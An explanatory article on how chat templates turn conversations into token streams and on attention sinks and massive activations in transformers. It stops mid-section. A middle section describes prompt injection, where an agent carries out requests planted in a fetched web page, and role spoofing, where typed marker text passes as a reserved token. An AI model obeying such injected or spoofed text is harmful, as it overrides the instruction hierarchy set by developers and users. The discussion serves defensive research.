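# How special formatting tokens anchor transformer attention and shape instruction following

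## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

Special formatting tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that represent structure, such as the start of the input or the end of a message, instead of words. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude need them because a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, takes a single sequence as its only input, so software has no separate way to indicate who wrote which sentence. The developer's instructions, the user's question, a web page the model has fetched and the model's own earlier replies all go into that sequence, and a handful of formatting tokens mark where one ends and the next begins. Some of these tokens also receive a very large share of the model's attention, the operation that moves information from one place in the text to another. Researchers disagree about what that attention does and whether it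 is related to how a model identifies the source of each instruction.

### From messages to tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and passes each one to the model as a number. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide to Alibaba's language models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". English text averages three or four characters per token. The model looks up each number in a table to get a learned vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long), and from then on works only with vectors.

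Most entries in the vocabulary are pieces of ordinary text, but developers reserve a few for formatting. These reserved tokens "carry structural meaning rather than linguistic content" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), and each has its own learned vector. One of them is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models, though not Qwen's, place before all other input.

A chat template turns a list of messages into a stream of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes its input as a list in which each message has content and a role that identifies its source. The `system` role is for the developer's standing directions, `user` is for the person asking, and `assistant` is for the model. Agents, which are models that call other software, also need a role for what that software returns, usually `tool`. Models that reason before answering have a role for their reasoning.

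Suppose a developer instructs a Qwen3 model to answer in one sentence and lets it call a weather service. A user asks whether it is raining in Oslo, the model requests the weather, and the service returns "light rain, 9 degrees". Qwen's template writes these messages as one sequence. The system message begins with a reserved opening token, the word "system" and a line break. The developer's instruction and a description of the weather service follow, and a reserved closing token ends the message. The user's message has the same structure, with the word "user" after the opening token and the question after the line break. The next message is labeled "assistant" and contains the weather request between two further markers. The weather report follows in a separate message, between another pair of markers. The template then adds an opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues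 from there, telling the user that it is raining and ending its reply with a closing token. Hugging Face warns that without the final opening token and the word "assistant", a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Qwen treats tool results as "special user messages", so the role word before the weather report is "user". Only the inner pair of markers separates the weather service's output from a request typed by the user. The role words are ordinary tokens, the same ones that appear in any sentence about users or systems.

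Other model families format conversations differently. OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, use a format that puts a tool result in a separate message with a tool role (*In harmony with gpt-oss*, 2026). The template of Google's Gemma 3 has only two roles, user and model. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the template renders a system message as a user turn and drops a tool message. Even two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, have different markers, so each model learns about the markers in its own template.

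### One marker, two encodings

In Qwen3, each message opens with a twelve-character string. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that this string can reach the model as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both encodings decode to the same text, so a log of the conversation does not show which one the model received. But the model receives different vectors. The reserved token has a single vector, which appeared at the start of every message during chat training, while the ordinary tokens have six vectors that appeared in all sorts of text.

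Only the reserved token can be a dependable sign of a boundary. Anyone who can put text into a conversation can type twelve characters, whereas the software that runs the model can keep the reserved token for the template's own use. Where it does so, a simple rule finds the source of any passage: go back to the nearest reserved opening token and read the role word right after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, note that a transformer with two layers is enough to carry out this rule. (For Qwen's tool results it takes one step more, since the role word there is "user" and the inner markers have to settle the matter.)

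Edelman and colleagues describe this kind of separation as the practice of modern chat templates, but Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 tokenizers of downloadable chat models and found that all of them, by default, turn marker text inside a message into the reserved token. The guarantee therefore comes from the serving software, not from the token itself.

### How attention works

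A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the token stream, and every layer adds to it. This vector is 2,880 numbers long in both models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the smaller model has 24 layers.

Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of many units that work side by side, the attention heads, of which gpt-oss has 64 per layer. A head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys serve for matching, while the value is what gets passed on. For position $i$ and every position $j$ up to and including $i$, the head computes a score

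$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query (64 in gpt-oss). The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. A final matrix maps the outputs of all heads back to full length, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

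The weights must sum to one because the denominator is the total of the numerators. Three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0, for example, get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting ten from every score, so that nothing matches well, leaves the weights exactly the same. A head of this kind can shift its attention from one token to another, but it cannot attend less overall. The gpt-oss models are an exception because OpenAI gave each of their heads an extra learned term in the denominator, which lets the weights on actual tokens sum to less than one, even close to zero.

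The limit $j \le i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The first token of the input can therefore attend only to itself, always with a weight of one, while every later position can attend to it. In Qwen's format the role word comes after the opening token, so the model can register a message's role only at the role word or later. The vector at the opening token can hold at most a guess about the role based on the earlier conversation. A closing token comes after the whole message, so its vector can draw on all of it.

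The formula so far does not depend on word order, so models add a position encoding. gpt-oss uses a common type called rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that grow with their position. The score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them as well as their contents. Every second layer of gpt-oss also limits its heads to a window of 128 tokens, so a system message from a thousand tokens back can reach the current position directly only in the other layers.

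The second part of each layer is a feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). It transforms the vector at each position separately and also adds its output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the token stream, and runs the model again.

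### Roles and their ranking

Role markers began as labels that people typed by hand. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that in 2020 a model given a bare question might continue with another question. People got around this by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The model had been trained on plenty of written dialogue, so an answer was the likely continuation. With ChatGPT, software added the labels instead of the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* presented the underlying format, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), which uses reserved tokens to mark the start and end of each message. The essay *Chat Templates* dates ChatML's documentation to March 2023. Qwen's template is a version of ChatML.

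A model learns to use these markers in instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations. Developers usually compute the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only on the tokens the assistant produces, including its reasoning. The model receives the user's and tools' tokens as input but, as Ye and colleagues explain, never has to predict them. Because this training doesn't score the model on identifying who wrote a passage, any record of the speaker has to develop because it helps the model produce good replies.

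Developers rely heavily on roles, especially to settle conflicts between instructions. The instruction hierarchy is the intended ranking of roles, in which system instructions outrank the user's and instructions in tool output have no authority. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a five-level ranking of system, developer, user, assistant and tool, from highest to lowest.

Role labels change a model's behaviour even when the text stays the same. Chen and colleagues planted a wrong arithmetic claim in a model's reasoning, repeated the identical claim under another role, and asked the model to check its work. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the claim in none of 30 problems when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, in 60 percent when a user message repeated it, and in 87 percent when a system message repeated it inside a block labelled "memory". It is less clear how much of this is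 due to the role itself. On Qwen2.5-72B, the rate was 70 percent with the memory block but only 30 percent when a nonsense word replaced "memory", so the wording around the claim accounted for much of the effect.

Prompt injection is a well-known failure of the ranking. Text from a low-ranking source gets a model to treat it as an instruction, as when an agent fetches a web page and carries out a request written there. One possible cause is role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from a role other than the one its markers assign. Prompt injection can also happen without role confusion, since a model might recognize that a request came from a web page and comply anyway. Role confusion, in turn, can happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which Claude wrote something that sounded like a user's command and later acted on it as though the user had given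 it.

Edelman and colleagues argue that a model may not learn to rely on the reserved tokens, even though a two-layer network could use them to find the right role, because many cues in ordinary training data lead to the same result. Short requests mostly come from users and blocks of structured data mostly come from tools, so a model that relies on such cues will assign nearly every role correctly without using a reserved token. Only text in which the cues conflict would reveal the difference, and ordinary conversations contain little of it. This argument concerns what training permits, and experiments are needed to find out which cues a given model actually relies on.

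### Three ways to look inside a model

Researchers use three methods to settle such questions. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a token's role, from the model's internal activations. If the probe works on text it was not trained on, the activations hold that property in readable form, though the model may not use it.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations as it runs. If adding a vector that separates user text from tool text makes the model more likely to follow instructions in a passage, that direction causally affects its behaviour.

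Activation patching copies an activation at a particular layer and position from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Zhan and colleagues did something similar at the input, replacing only the vector at each marker's position.

### The questions at issue

The first token of the input and some of the formatting tokens often act as attention sinks, tokens that receive far more attention than their content warrants. They also often carry massive activations, single values at least a thousand times the median. Although the formatting markers separate the speakers, the attention they receive doesn't show that a model uses them to keep track of who is speaking, or that it loses track when that attention lapses. Each of those claims needs its own evidence. Attention might gather at a token because it holds something useful, or because the weights must sum to one and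 some token has to receive them. Even if the markers do store information, it need not be about the speaker. A model could also have an accurate record of the speaker in its activations and still follow the wrong instruction, in which case the markers wouldn't explain its mistake.

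## Where attention sinks and outlier activations appear, and how they form

Researchers discovered attention sinks while trying to limit the memory that language models use on long texts. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation this store outgrows the available memory. One way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, the model's perplexity rose to 5,158. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. When the book's first four tokens were kept along with the latest 1,020, perplexity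 was 5.40.

The opening words of a book matter little to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. But the model needs some tokens in those positions, and the attention weights show why. Over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the last token in Llama-2-7B often gave more than half of its attention to the first token, in every layer except the bottom two. If the other 4,095 tokens all had the same score, the first token would need a score $\ln 4095$, or about 8.3, higher to receive half of the weight. Dropping such a token from memory removes most of the softmax denominator, so the weights on all the remaining tokens increase sharply.

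Some models need more than one initial token in memory. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with none, 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspected that this was because developers cut the training text into chunks at arbitrary points, so almost any token could come first. To check, they trained small models of 160 million parameters, one of them with the same extra token at the start of every training text. That model needed only the extra token, while an otherwise identical model trained without it did better with two initial tokens than with one. Falcon-7B depends less heavily on its sink, with a perplexity of 17.90 without the first token and 12.12 with it.

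Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how many heads give the first token of a 64-token text more than 30 percent of their attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99 percent of heads did, and 91 percent still did when the text consisted of random tokens. Even a model with 14 million parameters had some such heads. Chat training barely changed the share in Llama-3-8B and lowered it only from 97 to 88 percent in Mistral-7B. The first-token sink therefore comes from pretraining on ordinary text, before chat training teaches a model to use a template.

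### Massive activations

Sink tokens, unlike their neighbours, usually also have a few enormous values in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, each layer has about 40,000 values, with a median magnitude of 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Sun and colleagues call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its layer. The largest in Mixtral-8x7B was about 7,100, and some in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000.

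These values occupy the same few dimensions of the residual vector whatever the input, such as dimensions 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. The tokens that carry them depend more on the model. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, Sun and colleagues found them only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also appear at the first full stop or line break, but not at later ones. LLaMA2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Falcon-40B also have them at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In Mixtral, most of these tokens are near the beginning of a long text.

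To test whether a model depends on its massive activations, researchers overwrote them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question sets from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the same number of medium-sized values to zero did no harm. When the researchers instead replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. LLaMA2-7B therefore depends on these values being present, but it performs as well when they carry no information about the text it is processing. The test covers only the massive values, so it doesn't show whether the other four thousand or so numbers at the same token hold something specific to the text.

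Massive activations are easy to confuse with "outlier features", which engineers who compress models had already described. A massive activation is a single large value at one token, while an outlier feature is a whole dimension with large values at many tokens. Under the definition Sun and colleagues adopted, those values must be above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 percent or more of the tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them is in a dimension that holds massive activations.

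### How the first token comes to stand out

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear suddenly in the second layer and stay nearly the same size until layer 30 of 32. Something in the first two layers must therefore distinguish the first token from the rest. Llama models have no vector that represents "position one", and the sink forms on whatever token comes first.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the process in Llama-2. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so the heads mostly attend to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so the heads return its own value there, while at later positions they return a mixture of several tokens' values. The two outputs differ enough that one unit in the first layer's MLP separates them without error.

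The second layer's MLP then writes the huge values. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to a learned pattern in its input and adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of the response. In Llama-2-7B, neurons 7890 and 10411 respond very strongly to the marked first token. When Yona and colleagues set the output of these sink neurons to zero, the first token's vector shrank sharply.

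*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) had already identified the same two neurons by a different method, ranking the units of the early MLPs by their response to the BOS token. The two papers also agree on the leading neurons in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights that feed five such neurons, about 0.0005 percent of the model's parameters, and average perplexity rose from 8 to 123. When they kept those weights and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices, it rose only to 21.

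Long repetitions test this account. When asked to repeat a single word many times, several models eventually drift into unrelated text. Yona and colleagues attribute the drift to how the first layer marks the first token. If nearly all the tokens are identical, a mixture of their values is the same as the value of one of them, so the output at a late repetition approaches what a lone first token would produce. The sink neurons then respond to the repeated tokens, which become sinks too. As the number of repetitions grew, the size of the repeated tokens' vectors rose toward that of the BOS token's vector, and disabling the sink neurons reduced both.

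Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a first-token sink fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models when the text was one token repeated from the start. In these models, all the tokens in such a text have identical vectors, so none stands out. GPT2-XL adds a different vector at each position, and 62 percent of its heads still had the sink.

This explanation is best supported for the sink neurons, which Yona and colleagues disabled in four models. Of the models they examined, only Llama-2 had a first attention layer that marked the token in this way. Even in Llama-2, repeating some words produced no sinks, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

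### From huge values to a constant key

A large number in the residual stream does not by itself attract attention. Before each attention layer the model normalises the vector at every position, and Llama models use the rule

$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} x_m^2},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $g_i$ is a learned factor for each dimension. At an ordinary token this only adjusts the scale. At a token with massive activations, the two huge values determine almost the whole of the denominator. Take a vector of 4,096 numbers in which two entries are 2,557 and −1,507, the averages that Sun and colleagues report for the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B. The denominator comes to about 46. A typical entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004, while the huge ones become roughly 55 and −32 before the learned factors apply.

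The attention layer therefore receives a vector with two large entries and almost nothing else, so little of the original word remains. Sun and colleagues saw this in LLaMA2-7B, where the word "Who" at the start of a text and a later line break had almost identical vectors after normalisation. The four values quoted above for that model are consistent with this. They form two pairs with nearly the same ratio, 1.69 and 1.68. If each pair belongs to one token, the large entries of the two tokens differ mainly in overall size, which normalisation removes.

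The key and the value are products of this vector with learned matrices, so they too are nearly constant. Gu and colleagues measured them in Llama-3-8B. From the second layer on, the first token's residual vector is far larger than other tokens' vectors, yet its keys and values are much smaller than theirs. A small key might seem a poor way to obtain a high score. But the score depends on an angle as well as on lengths:

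$$q_t \cdot k_1 = \lVert q_t \rVert \, \lVert k_1 \rVert \cos\theta .$$

The first token's key has a small norm, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, and the high cosine similarity makes up for the small norm. Ordinary tokens' keys point in other directions. In LLaMA2-7B, many of the scores between ordinary tokens are negative, so the sink's slightly positive score is enough to give it most of the attention weight.

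Because the sink's value vector is small, all that attention adds little to the output. What it does add is nearly the same at every position and for every text, which is why Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. (What use the model has for such a constant is disputed.)

Normalisation explains how massive activations produce a sink in these models, but sinks can also form without normalisation or massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple squashing function in place of every normalisation layer. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, far below the threshold for a massive activation. Attention still gathered on a few tokens, though less strongly.

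### The circuit in GPT-2

The most complete causal account so far concerns an old and small model. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It differs from Llama in two ways that matter here. It adds a learned position vector to each token at the input, and its queries include a learned constant $b$. With $q_i = W_q x_i + b$, the dot product that determines the score splits into two parts:

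$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_q x_i)\cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j .$$

The second part depends only on the token that receives the attention. If this part is large for one token, every later position attends to that token more, whatever the later position contains.

In GPT-2, the first layer's MLP turns the first token's vector into a signal with three very large entries, in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. The key matrix then maps this signal to a key that lines up with $b$ in nearly all heads. Each step was tested on 300 short pieces of prose, mathematics and code by altering the model and measuring the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position.

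| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's own vector, keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| After the first MLP, swap the transformed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| After the first MLP, swap the raw position vectors instead | 0.557 |
| Set the constant $b$ to zero | 0.251 |
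| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Zero the three matching columns of the key matrix | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns of the key matrix | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the sink depends almost entirely on the first token's position vector, not on which token it is. Removing $b$ or the three columns weakens the sink but doesn't eliminate it, so the model must have other ways of producing it.

No part of this circuit is essential to sinks in general. Llama models form sinks without a constant in their queries. Researchers have also found sinks in transformers without MLPs, and Gu and colleagues found them in a model without position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that models learn to form sinks using whatever components their architecture has. If so, a detailed finding about one model family may not apply to another.

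### What training has to do with it

Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-type models, each with about 60 million parameters, to find what causes the attention sink. In their standard set-up, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 out of 20,000 and then grew. It did not appear when they trained on a small amount of repeated text.

The sink can also move. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink always formed on that token instead of the first. When they gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zeros, the sink moved from the text to that key. A head apparently needs a key that is always available, and in ordinary training the first token provides it.

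Softmax seems to cause both attention sinks and massive activations. Gu and colleagues trained two models with one billion parameters, one with ordinary softmax attention and one that computes each weight independently, without requiring the weights to sum to one. Sinks appeared in 45 percent of heads in the first model and about 2 percent in the second, which also had no massive activations. The two models had similar prediction losses, 3.07 and 3.10.

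### The BOS token and differences between models

Sun and colleagues ran most of their tests without a BOS token, but adding one can move the sink. When Oh and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." without a BOS token, the massive activations and the sink were at the first full stop rather than the first word. When they added a BOS token at the start, both moved to it. The result without a BOS token contradicts Sun and colleagues, who list Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at the first token.

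Oh and colleagues then inserted the BOS token in the middle or at the end of the text, where it does not normally appear. Some models responded to the first position, some to the BOS token itself, and some to both.

| Model | First word, no BOS token | First full stop, no BOS token | BOS token placed later in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | yes | yes | no |
| Llama-2-13B | yes | no | no |
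| Phi-3-mini | yes | no | no |
| Llama-3-8B | yes | no | yes |
| Mistral-7B | no | yes | yes |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | no | no | yes |
| Gemma-2-27B | no | no | no |

Each entry in the table shows whether a model has massive activations at a given token. Every model in the table has them at the BOS token when that token comes first.

Owen and colleagues confirmed that Gemma-7B and the two smaller Gemma-2 models have no massive activations without a BOS token. They also repeated the zeroing test on a wider range of models and found that many of these models did not show the severe damage Sun and colleagues had seen. With a BOS token in place, zeroing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.1 to almost 9,000 for Llama-2-7B, from 5 to 26,000,000 for Mistral-7B, and from 11 to 110 for Falcon-7B. But it rose only from 4.9 to 5.3 for Falcon-2-11B, from 6.4 to 7.1 for Gemma-2-9B, and from 6.1 to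 6.2 for Phi-4. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations to remove. Owen and colleagues could not find a feature that reliably separates the fragile models from the others. They also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, which are exceptions to the rule that these activations appear only at delimiters and words with little meaning.

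### Sinks that form in the middle layers

The sinks described so far arise in early layers and last almost to the end of the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found others that arise later. They fed a model's long written reasoning on competition mathematics problems to models from 11 families and looked for tokens whose residual vector pointed in almost the same direction as the BOS token's (cosine above 0.95).

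In DeepSeek-14B, a Qwen model retrained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, the BOS token and the two chat-template tokens after it are all attention sinks. All three become sinks in the same early layer and remain sinks equally long, so Wong and colleagues class them as primary sinks. Most of the other models had just one primary sink per text.

In DeepSeek-14B, some tokens far into the same texts, at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768, behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks. Wong and colleagues call these secondary sinks. They are mostly digits, line breaks, spaces and punctuation. They receive less attention than the BOS token, and some last for only two layers, others for 22. They emerge where the BOS token's share of attention is lowest, so they may compensate for it.

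An MLP also creates these sinks, but in a much later layer. The vectors of 75 future sinks had little in common with the BOS token's vector when they entered the MLP of layer 22, but the MLP's output for them pointed almost exactly in the BOS direction. The larger that output, the more attention the token received and the longer it remained a sink. Earlier layers also contribute. Tokens that would become sinks already formed a separate cluster at layer 19, and replacing their activations with those of an average token before layer 22 often prevented the sink. Later replacements did so more reliably.

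Secondary sinks are common in Qwen models and their descendants, at least above the smallest sizes. Phi-4 also had one detected per text, while Llama-3.1 and CodeLlama had none. Training on mathematics greatly increases their number. Over the same 30 texts, Wong and colleagues counted 7 in Qwen2-7B and 68,709 in Qwen2-Math-7B, which is Qwen2-7B trained further on a large amount of mathematics. Later training can therefore create many sinks, even though the main sink at the start of the text forms during pretraining.

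### Message markers in the middle of a conversation

The main sink in a chat is often a formatting token simply because formatting tokens come first. Qwen models have no BOS token, so their main sink is probably the token that opens the system message. The same token opens every later message, but its role there is much less certain.

If a model forms sinks only at the first position, as Llama-2-13B seems to, the marker that opens the fifth message should be no more of a sink than the words around it. If it forms them at particular tokens, as Gemma-2-9B does with BOS, the marker could be a sink wherever it appears. Oh and colleagues moved the BOS token and showed that a reserved token can carry massive activations deep in a text, at least in Llama-3, Mistral and the smaller Gemma-2 models. But BOS is a special case because it begins texts throughout pretraining, when sinks form, whereas a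 model learns its message markers mainly in chat training.

Evidence from other delimiters is mixed. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, uses a special token to separate passages, and Xiao and colleagues found that this token receives most of the attention in most layers. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations. Chat training can also remove a sink's massive activations. Sun and colleagues saw them disappear from the line break in Mixtral-8x7B after fine-tuning, and many templates use line breaks to help mark messages.

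The template tokens that Wong and colleagues identified as sinks are at the very beginning of the input, next to BOS. Their texts each contain one problem and one long solution, with no later turns. Gu and colleagues compared chat models with their predecessors using a measure that covers only the first token. These experiments therefore do not show whether the tokens that open and close later messages receive as much attention as a sink, or whether the amount depends on the role that follows.

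Whether later markers acquire massive activations matters for any theory in which markers encode who is speaking. If a later marker did acquire them, normalisation would shrink everything else in its vector before the next attention layer, so its key and value would be nearly the same for a user's message as for a tool's. A marker that draws only moderate attention, without massive activations, could still have keys and values that differ between speakers.

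## The view that sinks let attention heads do nothing

An attention head can't give every token zero weight, because its weights must sum to one. One explanation of attention sinks is that they let a head contribute almost nothing despite this constraint. When no token is relevant, the head puts most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this a no-op, short for "no operation". On this view, a sink regulates how much a head contributes but supplies no information itself.

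Suppose a head compares its query with 1,000 ordinary keys, all with a score of 0, and with one sink that has a score of 9. The sink's weight is

$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + 1000\,e^{0}} \approx \frac{8103}{9103} \approx 0.89 .$$

The ordinary tokens share the other 11 percent. If the sink's value vector is near zero, the head adds only about a tenth of what it would add without the sink. The sink's score acts as a threshold that a match has to beat. If one ordinary key matches the query well, with a score of 12, its token takes about 95 percent of the weight and the sink less than 5, so the head works at almost full strength.

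*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and finds sinks at separators in BERT, at first tokens and delimiters in language models, and at plain background patches in vision models. All of these carry little content, so a head loses little by treating them as blank.

### A head that waits for an apostrophe

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In their example, the BOS token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

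One head is only one example, but small value vectors at the sink are common. Gu and colleagues measured them in Llama-3-8B, as described above.

### How sinks slow the mixing of tokens

Barbero and colleagues also explain why a deep model would need so many idle heads. Every attention layer adds to each token's vector a weighted average of value vectors from the text. If layer after layer averages over many tokens, the vectors grow alike and the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or non-linear steps, the distance between the vectors and their common average shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers have both, which slows the shrinking, but Barbero and colleagues argue that this "over-mixing" remains a danger in deep models and long texts.

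They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input alters the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers, and they prove an upper limit:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i} .$$

A path is a route from token $i$ to token $j$ with one step per layer. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over all heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the step stays at the same token. $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Attention that goes to the sink is missing from every path between ordinary tokens, and the effect compounds because the weights along a path are multiplied. If sinks cut the weights between ordinary tokens to a tenth in each of three layers, the product of the weights falls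 to a thousandth for a path that uses attention in all three. The formula gives only an upper bound, and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows how sinks could limit mixing but doesn't measure how much they do.

Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. With the BOS token in place, the other tokens' vectors changed little. When BOS was removed, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. This result fits the theory, but Gemma was not trained to work without BOS, so removing it may damage the model and spread changes more widely for reasons unrelated to sinks.

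*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) adds some support for this view. The researchers scored how broadly each token spreads its attention. The score was above 0.7 in the early layers of several models and dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appeared at the BOS token. They conclude that early layers mix information between tokens and that sinks then largely stop the mixing through the middle of the network.

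### Longer texts and larger models

If sinks prevent over-mixing, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. Barbero and colleagues tested the second prediction by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks. Sinks became more common with longer texts, then levelled off. The models reached similar losses.

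To test the effect of size, they compared Meta's three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that give the BOS token more than 80 percent of their attention on average. The share was 46 percent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent with 70 billion and 78 percent with 405 billion. The sample is only three models, which differ in both depth and number of heads, but the share rises with size, as predicted.

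A later experiment on text length is harder to reconcile with the theory. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained Llama-type models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Raising the maximum length from 256 tokens to 4,096 increased the share of sink heads only from 42 to 46 percent, which could mean the increase had already levelled off at 256. But when they computed the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the share fell to 13 percent, and at positions from 2,048 to 4,096 it fell to 1 percent. Under the theory, a model trained only to predict text deep inside a long context should, if anything, be at greater risk of over-mixing and so have more sink heads.

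Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose instead that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words. Such a head doesn't need distant tokens, and the sink absorbs the attention they would otherwise get. The two explanations differ on why a model restricts attention, but in both, heads use the sink to hold attention weight, not to get information.

### Does the BOS token matter?

If a sink only has to be available to every later token, any first token should work. Barbero and colleagues tested this with models of 120 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. In a model trained without a fixed first token, 65 percent of heads had a sink at the first position, whether or not the test text began with BOS. In a model trained with BOS always at the start, 91 percent did. Both models reached a loss of 2.69 on new text, so the fixed token gave more heads a sink without improving predictions.

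However, the second model depended on its BOS token. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from the test text, the sinks vanished and the loss jumped to 7.56. Training can tie the sink to one particular token, even though BOS is not inherently a sink. The jump also matters for interpreting the perturbation test in Gemma, since a model may perform very poorly without the BOS token it was trained with.

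### A proof for tasks that wait for a trigger

These experiments show that models use sinks, but not that models need them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that models do need them for one kind of task. The task imitates heads such as the apostrophe head and a Llama-2-7B head that is active on computer code and idle on Wikipedia text.

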